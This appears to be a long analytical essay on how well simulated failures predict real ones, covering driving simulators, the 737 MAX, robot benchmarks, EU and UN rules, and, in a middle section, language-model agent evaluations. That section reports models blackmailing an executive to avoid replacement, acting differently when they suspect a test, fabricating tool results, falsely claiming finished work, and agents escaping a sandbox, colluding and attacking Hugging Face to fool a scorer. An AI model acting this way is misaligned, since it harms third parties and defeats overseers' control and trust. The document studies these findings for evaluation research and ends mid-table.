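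Waymo could test its method more directly on recordings where nobody took over. Engineers would stop the recording at some moment, simulate the next few seconds, and compare the result with what the car and the other road users did. Recordings of near misses would be the most useful, since almost any simulator can predict an uneventful drive on an empty road. Takeovers after which the simulator predicted no contact also need this kind of check, because those are the cases where it could have missed a collision.

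Simulations that start from less information are even weaker. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior* reconstructed serious crashes between human drivers and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The only collisions left unchanged were those in which another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind. The paper warns about simulating individual crashes from police reports alone and about uncertainty in how the automated system would perform.

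### A warning that Boeing blamed on the simulator

People argued about a danger seen in a 737 MAX simulator only after the airliner had crashed. In November 2016, before the aircraft entered service, a senior Boeing pilot flew it in a simulator and messaged a colleague that MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, was "running rampant". His messages also show that he had just learned that MCAS operated at much lower speeds than he had thought.

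Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In October 2019, messages became public in which a Boeing pilot had described MCAS misbehaving in a simulator. Boeing said he had been reacting to a simulator program that wasn't working properly and was still being tested. A jury acquitted him in 2022 of fraud charges over what he had told regulators, but the verdict didn't settle whether the simulator had been at fault.

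Even if Boeing's explanation is correct, the messages contained a real warning. The simulator may have exaggerated the movements, but MCAS did operate at low speeds in the real aircraft, and an engineer who dismissed the whole episode as a simulator artifact would have overlooked this.

Engineers could have investigated the strange behavior in 2016 with little effort by replaying the same conditions in a second simulator with the actual flight software and comparing the results with flight-test data. That would have shown whether the simulator or the aircraft needed repair, and it would have made people look closely at what MCAS did at low speed. The investigation still might not have prevented the crashes, since nobody mentions a faulty sensor in the messages.

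### Repairs that pass the test but leave the fault

Even a correct warning may not lead to a complete repair. Dan (2026) measured this in *RoboDx* by putting faults into the navigation software of a simulated robot and asking AI coding agents to repair it. To pass, a repair had to make the robot drive correctly in 21 simulated missions the agent had never seen, and satisfy some other checks.

In one example, the robot steered back towards its route with only a tenth of the proper strength and lacked a speed limit to slow it down in turns. The weak steering alone caused 6 of the 21 missions to fail, and both faults together caused 16 to fail. The missing speed limit alone caused no failures, because a robot that steers properly turns quickly enough without it. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, repaired the steering but did not add the speed limit, and the robot then passed every mission.

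This was typical. Across 50 tasks with two faults, 49 of the model's repairs passed, but only 17 removed both faults. The prompt had asked for minimal repairs, and without that request 24 of 50 repairs removed both. Some of the 32 faults that remained under the original prompt may not matter much, since 18 were settings whose correct values the documentation didn't give. But software with a missing speed limit or safety stop could pass every simulated test and run normally for years, until something else breaks and the missing protection contributes to an accident.

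In *RoboBugBench*, Tuzikov (2026) found a related problem using real bugs in a widely used robot navigation system. Tuzikov wrote 11 fake repairs that hid a failure without fixing its cause. All 11 passed the simulated tests, as did five correct repairs. Comparing the spread of results over repeated runs, instead of checking each run against fixed limits, caught 4 of the 11 without rejecting any correct repairs. The other seven went undetected because they had little or no effect on what the tests recorded, such as the robot's position and speed. More simulated runs wouldn't help here, but recording more of the software's internal state could.

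The same study shows that a simulator artifact can easily look like a reproduced bug. Tuzikov prepared 38 bugs and kept the 33 for which the faulty and repaired software behaved differently in repeated simulations. For some of the five withdrawn bugs, the apparent difference came from the timing of the test mission, not the bug.

Simulation can also help identify the cause of a failure. Dan gave four current AI models measurements of a faulty robot and a list of possible causes, but not the code. The models named the right cause in 27 to 38 of 94 cases. When they also saw what the simulator predicted for each possible cause, they were right in 89 to 94. Investigators of a real crash could work the same way, by simulating each suspected fault and comparing the results with the recorded data. They would probably succeed less often, because Dan's faulty robot was itself simulated and the prediction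 for the true cause matched the measurements exactly. On a real machine, the reality gap would make the match less exact, and two causes might fit equally well.

### What testers expect to find only on the vehicle

The bug histories suggest that simulation could reproduce most faults, yet people who test automated cars still expect trouble on the road. Song and colleagues interviewed nine of them, from nine companies in six countries. They trust simulation more for planning than for vision, and said they need real hardware to find communication delays and hardware failures. Some of the hardest cases were critical failures that happened only occasionally and didn't recur when engineers repeated the same conditions. None of the testers knew a general solution.

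One tester described problems getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions, partly because of limits on sending data across borders. Without a complete log, engineers can't set up a matching simulation to check whether the simulator would have shown the failure.

Sanghi, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicles at Cyngn, Cruise and Argo AI, gives a more detailed account in *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles* (2026):

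- **Clocks drift apart.** The camera and lidar then disagree slightly about when something happened, and the car may brake late.
- **Sensors move.** Vibration, temperature changes and repairs shift them a little, so the software works from slightly wrong positions that still look plausible.
- **The computer gets overloaded.** Dense traffic, logging and recovery from errors can all demand computing power at once, although average performance on the test bench looked fine.
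- **The software and the vehicle disagree about the vehicle's condition.** After a reset, for example, the driving software may send commands that the vehicle no longer accepts.

Sanghi gives no counts, and the interview sample is only nine testers, seven of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts. But these accounts don't contradict the ArduPilot results. Most ArduPilot bugs were errors in the logic of a fairly simple program, which a simulator runs unchanged. The problems Sanghi describes come from interactions between parts of a physical vehicle. Many of them can occur even when every program is correct, and a history of bug fixes would leave out a problem like a loose camera mount.

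Engineers can add some of these problems to a simulator once they know about them, for instance by delaying one sensor's data by a few hundredths of a second or rotating a simulated camera by half a degree. They need measurements from vehicles in service to choose realistic values.

### Successful warnings leave no crash

A more basic bias is that field records omit dangers that developers found in simulation and fixed. These dangers never cause field failures, so nobody can count them as correct predictions. According to VentureBeat, Waymo's engineers use simulated contacts to develop and test software changes, and add the situations to a library for testing later versions. If one of those changes prevents a real crash, that crash won't appear in later records.

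Suppose simulation finds 60 of a new vehicle's 70 real dangers. The developers fix all 60, and the other 10 later cause accidents. Simulation missed the danger behind every accident in the field record, so it seems to have caught nothing, although it caught 86% of the dangers. If the developers had ignored the warnings, the same simulator would have looked excellent, because most of the accidents would have matched an earlier simulated failure.

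False alarms are just as hard to count, because after developers change the software in response to a simulated failure, a clean field record could mean either that the change worked or that the danger never existed.

The drone study avoided much of this problem by using a frozen, older version of the software that still contained the faults. The researchers could look for them in simulation and then on a real drone, regardless of what the developers had fixed since. Companies could do the same with old versions of their own software, preferably on a closed site. They could also try a sample of simulated failures on the real machine before fixing them, which would add a few days to each repair but give a direct estimate of the recurrence rate.

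An easier source of evidence is the list of dangers that developers know about but haven't fixed. Two of the testers whom Song and colleagues interviewed said that limited time and equipment can restrict test coverage or force teams to accept known limitations. If a company recorded the date and predicted circumstances of each unfixed danger, it would have predictions that predate any accidents and could later check which dangers had occurred in the field. The resulting rate would probably underestimate how often simulated dangers in general occur in the field, because developers are most likely to leave unfixed the ones they consider rare or harmless.

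## Language-model agents in simulated and real settings

The simulated world for a language-model agent consists of text: an invented company, its staff and their emails, and tools that return plausible replies when the agent uses them. Unlike a robot simulator, it doesn't have to reproduce friction or camera noise. Sending an email in such a test is the same action as sending one in a real job, except that nobody receives the message.

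For language models, the reality gap lies in the scene and how the model interprets it. A scene may be implausible, or plausible but so rare that it reveals little about ordinary use. The model may also infer that it is being tested and change its behavior. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. The car and robot studies didn't have this problem, because a driving network can't conclude that it's in a simulator and drive more carefully as a result.

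### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known simulated danger of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that reads a company's email and can send messages without approval. The main version of the scene worked like this:

1. The instructions tell the model that its primary goal is to serve American interests.
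2. Emails reveal that the company is changing to a global strategy. An executive called Kyle will replace Alex later that day with a model that has the opposite goal.
3. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair.
4. Further emails suggest that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody who could overrule Kyle is reachable.
5. The model writes out its reasoning and then acts. Another model, helped by a simple text search, checks whether it attempted blackmail.

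The team ran the scene 100 times with each model. They also ran a version in which the replacement was a better model with the same goals, so there was no goal conflict. The table gives blackmail rates for seven of the 16 models.

| Model | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
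| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

These rates depend heavily on details of the scene. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero without the goal conflict, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from zero to 12% after a small addition to the prompt. In a second scene, where the model could leak secret defense blueprints to a competitor, Claude Opus 4 did so in 2% to 84% of runs, depending on which of eight goals its instructions gave it. A model's blackmail rate therefore means little without a description of the scene.

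The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, misbehave more often. The rates for those two probably exaggerate the danger, as the worst cases from any search do. The high rates for models from other developers are more convincing, because the researchers had not revised the prompts to make those models misbehave.

### Few options and a convenient secret

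Anthropic acknowledges that the scene leaves the model almost no good way to protect its goal. The team closed off the alternatives on purpose so that misbehavior would take one easily counted form, while a real job would usually offer other choices, such as raising the problem with someone else. The scene also puts the important facts close together, which Anthropic compares to "Chekhov's gun", the storytelling rule that a gun shown early in a play should go off later. A model may use the affair because it seems to be there for that purpose. In a real mailbox, a model might miss the same emails among thousands of others.

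Anthropic's reply relies on a further experiment, in which researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model concluded that the scene was real in 21.4% and a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. Anthropic suggests that more realistic scenes might therefore produce more blackmail.

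The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that believing the scene was real caused the blackmail. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning beliefs at random, so whatever led it to call a scene real may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A stronger experiment would vary the realism, for example by scattering the key emails through a full mailbox in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

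The notice, only a few lines long, itself also lowered the blackmail rate by more than 50 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in at least 86% of runs without the notice and in between 16% and 30% of runs with it, depending on what happened in the runs without a verdict.

Anthropic's reply also doesn't address how common such scenes are. As with the hazards staged for robots, the rate of harm in ordinary use depends on this too. Adding up over every kind of scene $k$ gives

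$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_k P(\text{scene } k)\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{scene } k)$$

The experiment measures how often a model misbehaves in a few scenes, but not how often such scenes arise in real use. Suppose that one task in 10 million resembled the blackmail scene and that a model blackmailed in 96% of those. The overall rate would be only about one in 10 million, but a billion tasks would produce about 96 cases.

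Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study. It didn't expect these exact scenarios to occur, but thought similar ones would become more likely as companies used more agents. Nobody has tested the scenario in a real company, so there is no measure of how often the behavior would recur there.

### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can avoid guessing how common a scene is by starting from real use. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI described tests built from users' conversations in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (December 2025). In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reported how well such tests forecast the behavior of new models:

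1. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and removes details that identify the users.
2. It cuts off each conversation after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The rate of each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, the same checks on real conversations give the observed rate.

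This is fairly close to a paired test, but it compares rates rather than individual cases, because the new model's users have different conversations.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The team finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the release but before looking at the results. The table shows six of the 20 rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
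|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

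In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across releases. The best success is in the second row of the table, where the simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple. For three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, and this wide range raises the correlation, much as mixing easy and hard robot tasks did.

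A more demanding test compares the simulation with a forecast that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories in which the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those. But nobody can identify those categories before release, and they are by definition the ones where the old rate was a poor forecast.

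The comparison with OpenAI's existing tests is fairer. Those tests use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of 13 large changes over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7.

In the published figures for GPT-5.4, nine forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, which is worrying for safety. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The same method would have revealed this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. A simulation can therefore reveal a problem and still badly underestimate how common it will be.

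To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so any remaining mismatch had to come from the replay system and not from a change in what users asked. The replay system caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software that generated the test replies differed from the software in the product, and they have since fixed the difference.

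### Agents that use tools

The comparison with real use covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and excluded OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and contact other services, so a replay on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the team instead had a language model imitate the tools. This model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only versions of online services. Another model then tried to tell the real run from the simulated one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

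This result is impressive, but it measures whether the simulation looks real to a model, not whether it predicts dangerous behavior. A better sign is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at roughly the same rates when it replayed its own coding tasks as it had in the original runs. The team published a prediction that the next model, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories, but it did not publish the rates it later observed.

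OpenAI says replaying conversations can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Scripted scenes can still produce such failures, so OpenAI recommends using replayed conversations to supplement red teaming.

### Can the model tell that it's a test?

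Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they look real to the model. To measure this with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to read each run and decide whether it came from a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that its behavior was being tested, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will check or score its work.

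| Source of the runs | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on a score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

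The first column shows what the model can recognize when asked, which is different from what it thinks about while working. It identified every SWE-Bench run as a test when asked, but never mentioned in its reasoning that its behavior was being tested. Among the 15 scheming tests, one accounted for nearly all of the 26.8%, and in 13 the figure was 4% or less. Developers can therefore write fictional scenarios that rarely prompt the model to mention being tested, though it may still suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

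A replayed conversation seems real because everything before the new reply is real. Developers can't replay a danger that has never occurred, such as an agent discovering an executive's affair on the day it is to be replaced, so they have to invent a scene, which is easier to recognize as artificial.

Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters if this changes its behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If models behave better when they suspect a test, as Anthropic's blackmail figures suggest, the tests will miss dangers. But a model that is trying to get a high score may behave worse because it detects the test.

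### A security test that became a real attack

In July 2026, agents behaved worse in a test and caused real harm. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which an agent has to exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. Some got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

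OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents knew they were in an evaluation, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how its scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They often continued even after writing that the attack was outside their task, but a few refused.

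Faults in the test contributed to the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into using the intended weakness. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating but thought the scoring program would check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

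An unrealistic test of an agent with tools can cause real harm if the agent can get out of the test environment, as happened here when the broken tasks led to a real intrusion. In a driving simulator, engineers could discard a failure caused by an impossible test as an artifact.

The incident is also relevant to the dispute over whether an exploit is one trick or a sign of a wider tendency. Days before the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the system that agents were misusing to communicate, which erased an earlier message board, but agents soon found another way to set one up.

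### From the test to ordinary use

The attack doesn't show how often ChatGPT or Codex would do something similar for a customer. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual cybersecurity filters. In a later evaluation based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. Testing a model without these may therefore greatly overstate the product's danger, but it is the right test for a company that runs the model that way internally.

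The 700 participants also can't count as 700 independent failures, because they read one another's messages and some took assignments from other agents. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Testing each agent alone would have missed this influence.

METR lists several limits of its own investigation. Its team had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records, and it expects that some of the agents' errors went unnoticed. It also didn't investigate whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, though there is some evidence from elsewhere that it was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

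Agents began leaving messages for one another during training in May, and late that month an internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. The behavior seen in training recurred in the July evaluation, with much worse consequences. OpenAI says it should have responded faster to the early signs.

There is less evidence from agents doing ordinary work. In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI says that it paused internal use of one such model after several incidents. It turned the failures into tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use. This suggests that simulated tests can predict real behavior when developers base them on real failures of similar length and complexity. OpenAI could make the evidence much stronger by publishing how often each failure occurred in the tests and in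 use, before and after the changes, as it did for ChatGPT's conversations.

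## How much weight a simulated failure deserves

Engineers usually have to choose whether to dismiss a simulated failure, investigate it or change the system before anyone knows whether the real system would fail too. The right choice depends partly on how often the simulator has been right before. The GoMentum tests with the hesitating pedestrian provide enough numbers for a rough calculation.

### More real failures among the passes

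On the track, the car was unsafe in 5 of 8 runs that repeated simulated failures and in 1 of 15 that repeated simulated passes. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91% for the recurrence rate and about 0.2% to 32% for the miss rate. These intervals are a little wider than the approximate ones given earlier.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests failed. Suppose the two track rates held for all of them:

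$$0.02 \times 0.625 = 0.0125 \qquad\qquad 0.98 \times 0.067 \approx 0.065$$

Then 1.25% of the tests would be real failures that the simulator caught, and about 6.5% would be real failures it missed. The missed failures would make up 0.065 ÷ (0.0125 + 0.065), or about 84%, of all real failures. That is about 85 missed and 16 caught.

A simulated failure is still much more worth investigating than a simulated pass, because at these rates it is about nine times as likely to be a real failure. But simulated passes outnumber simulated failures 49 to 1, so most real failures are among the passes.

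The 84% is only an illustration. The 15 track runs of cases that passed in simulation aren't independent, because they repeated five cases. Ten of those runs, including the only unsafe one, were of the cases that Fremont and colleagues considered marginal. If marginal cases made up a tenth of all simulated passes, and the other passes never failed on the track, the share of real failures that the simulator missed would drop from 84% to about 44%.

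The simulator may not have been wrong about the unsafe run, because a small error in starting the dummy can turn a marginal case into a slightly different one that the simulator would have classed as unsafe.

The share of real failures that fall among the passes depends mostly on the miss rate. It ranges from about 14% to 96% across the confidence interval for the miss rate, but only from about 78% to 93% across the interval for the recurrence rate. More track runs of simulated failures would therefore do little to narrow the estimate.

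If more than about 1.3% of the tests that passed in simulation would fail on the track, then most real failures come from tests that passed in simulation. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, engineers would have to rerun about 230 of those tests, chosen at random, on the track without a failure.

Few teams can do that, but they can divide their track time between simulated failures and simulated passes. At the GoMentum rates, engineers would see an unsafe run about once in every 1.6 repeats of a simulated failure and once in every 15 repeats of a simulated pass. If the aim is to find faults quickly, most of the track time should probably go to simulated failures. A fixed share should still go to randomly drawn passes, to measure the miss rate.

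### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Adding the caught and missed failures gives a corrected estimate that the car would be unsafe 7.8% of the time in this scenario, almost four times the simulator's 2%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a more careful way to make such corrections.

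Engineers run a large number of tests in the simulator only. They also draw a small number of tests at random and run each of those both in the simulator and on the real robot. The pairs show how far the simulator is off on average, and the engineers add that difference to the simulated average:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulation-only tests, $n$ is the number of pairs, $f$ is a simulated result and $y$ is a real one. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated real failure rate.

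In an invented example, a robot fails 20% of 1,000 simulated tests. In 50 tests run both in simulation and in reality, it fails 22% of the simulated ones and 14% of the real ones, so the simulated failure rate is 8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 8 points from the original 20% gives a corrected estimate of 12%.

Engineers have to choose at random which simulated tests to pair with real-world tests. If they pair only the most dramatic simulated failures, the average difference between simulated and real-world results will describe only those failures.

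The variance of the estimate shows whether the simulation has helped:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{y-f}^2}{n}, \qquad \sigma_{y-f}^2 = \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f$$

The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the simulated results, the real results and the difference between them, and $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results in the pairs. If the engineers ignored the simulator and averaged the $n$ real tests, the variance would be $\sigma_y^2/n$. Running more simulations reduces only the term with $N$, so pairing is no better than using the real tests alone if the differences vary as much as the real results do. When simulated and real results have the same variance, pairing helps only if $\rho$ is above 0.5.

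In the invented example, the robot failed 7 of the 50 real tests and 11 of the 50 simulated ones. The benefit depends on how many tests it failed both in reality and in simulation.

| Failed in both | Failed only on the real robot | Failed only in simulation | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 points |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 5.7 points |

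The 50 real tests alone would give a standard error of 4.9 points. The simulator improves on that only if it caught all seven real failures, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 74 real tests. If it missed one, there is no benefit, and if it missed two, the corrected estimate is worse than the one from the real tests alone.

The robot experiments by Badithela and colleagues show similar limits. A Franka arm had to pick up toy kitchen objects and put them on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for a successful grasp. For a policy trained only to move a tomato, the team paired real and simulated tests on 60 objects and simulated up to 700 more. The paired scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The team estimates that the simulator reduced the number of real tests needed for an interval that narrow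 by over 25%.

For a version of the π0 policy, the saving was about 20% when the test included four starting positions, one of them hard. That position was also harder in simulation, so the simulated and real scores were correlated. When the researchers left it out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulated scores distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but couldn't predict the smaller differences among the easy ones.

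Some of the mismatch comes from chance, and engineers can reduce that part without extra work on the real robot. For each real starting position, the team averaged 20 simulated runs from points within a 2-centimetre square, which made the simulated score steadier.

The extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The statistical guarantee depends on both sets coming from the same source, so it holds only approximately here.

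The method is also less useful for rare dangers because it corrects an average. If a robot injures someone in one run out of 10,000, 50 pairs will almost certainly include no injury, and 50 real runs without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of nearly 6%. A corrected average doesn't show which simulated failures would happen in reality.

### Paths close enough for a guarantee

Engineers can also prove that some individual simulated results hold on the road if they know the real car always stays within a certain distance of its simulated path.

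At GoMentum, a run counted as safe if the car's centre stayed more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's. Suppose the real car is never more than half a metre from where the simulated car was at the same moment, and the pedestrian moves identically in both runs. The distance between car and pedestrian can then differ by at most half a metre between the two runs. A simulated closest approach of more than 3 metres therefore guarantees a safe real run, and one of less than 2 metres guarantees an unsafe one. If the simulated closest approach is between 2 and 3 metres, the real run could be safe or unsafe.

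With that bound, the simulated failure F2, at 1.91 metres, would have to be unsafe on the track as well. F1, at 2.23 metres, could be safe or unsafe there.

Real and simulated cars also differ in timing, so Fremont and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Skorokhod distance. A program stretches or squeezes the timing of one path to match it to the other, then takes the larger of the biggest time shift in seconds and the biggest remaining gap in metres. The distance is the smallest value that any such match can give. Two paths that are identical except for a 1-metre gap at one point have a distance of 1, and so do two identical paths that are 1 second apart.

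For four track runs with accurate position records, the average distance between the real path and five simulated repeats was between 5 and 11. The largest value, 10.9, was for the run in which the car hit the dummy. Even if the whole mismatch were in position, a distance of 5 would mean that only a simulated gap of more than 7.5 metres could guarantee safety, and the largest among the seven cases was 5.95 metres. Nor could a simulated failure guarantee a real one, since the simulated gap would have to be less than zero. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to find useful tests but not to derive guarantees.

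Averaging the mismatch over the whole path gave much smaller values, about 0.9 to 1.4. That average can't support a guarantee, because a collision can happen in a single moment.

Better simulators would shrink these distances, but repeated simulations of the same run, which were 1.1 to 3.7 apart, would still differ. A distance measured in four runs also isn't a limit on what can happen in the next one. To guarantee a limit, engineers would need a reason to believe that it holds in every case they apply it to, including cases nobody has driven.

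### What EU and UN rules require of a driving simulator

Regulators don't require guarantees of this kind. In the EU, a manufacturer that uses simulation to get a fully automated vehicle approved has to show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. As with Pentagon accreditation, the assessment defines the range of uses for which the simulator's results count. The 2022 regulation from the European Commission requires the manufacturer to:

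- justify why the remaining difference between simulated and real results is acceptable for the aim of the test
- explore the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make it unstable or unrealistic
- identify the settings that influence the results most
- measure how much the results of random models vary, and make it possible to repeat any run exactly
- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where needed
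- document all of this in a "simulation handbook"

The approval authority reviews the documents and may carry out its own physical tests. A safety margin works much like the path guarantee. For instance, if the simulated gap to a pedestrian could be wrong by half a metre, the manufacturer could require a gap of 3 metres in simulation when 2.5 metres would be enough on the road.

The regulation doesn't give a number for how closely simulated and real results must match. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains in its guidance that simulators and their uses differ too much for general thresholds to be practical. It also warns that comparison with real data is not enough by itself, because such data are hard to get and cover only some conditions. The guidance therefore also covers how the manufacturer manages the simulator, how experienced the staff are and where the data come from,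 with 0-to-4 scales for rating several of these.

That is a reasonable way to judge a whole simulator, but a good score for management wouldn't have revealed the overly clean sensor data that hid the model car's failures. The regulation also seems too ambitious in requiring the manufacturer to choose enough comparison scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them. The snow tests in Munich show how hard that is, since a simulator that matched the real car in sun and cloud still missed two of the three places where the car failed in snow.

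The regulation's reporting rules could help check simulated predictions later. Manufacturers must report serious events promptly and submit a yearly report showing that the vehicles' safety in use is consistent with the assessment made before approval. If that assessment listed the simulated failures that the manufacturer had dismissed, the yearly report could show whether any had happened in use.

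In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* changed the rules for automated valet parking but left the simulator requirements as they were.

The UN has two new sets of rules on automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that one of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, was adopted on June 24, 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it is a non-binding template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can turn into national law. The other, a parallel UN Regulation, binds the countries that apply it and is for the EU, Japan, South Korea and others that approve vehicles before sale.

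That binding regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on July 30, 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both texts put less weight on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in use and a "safety case", which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft also lets authorities require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

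*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by the testing-software vendor Foretellix, quotes a provision that assessors must check the combined coverage of simulated, track and road tests. One kind of test could then fill a gap in another. That makes sense for snow, which a track can provide and a simulator may not.

These requirements mainly guard against relying on passes from a poor simulator. The EU's simulator rules contain no procedure for deciding whether a simulated failure is real, but they suggest treating failures and passes consistently. If a manufacturer dismisses a failure because the simulator handles wet roads badly, it should also stop counting passes on simulated wet roads as evidence of safety.

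### The simulator's record with similar failures

An engineer judging a new simulated failure should first check how often similar failures from the same simulator have recurred outside simulation. An overall figure can hide large differences between kinds of failure, as VLA-Arena's average correlation did.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* measures those differences. For each robot policy, it scores four kinds of change to a test by how much each reduced the policy's success, from 0 for the least damaging to 1 for the most. The table shows averages over five policies.

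| Change to the test | Real arm | REALM simulator | VLA-Arena simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
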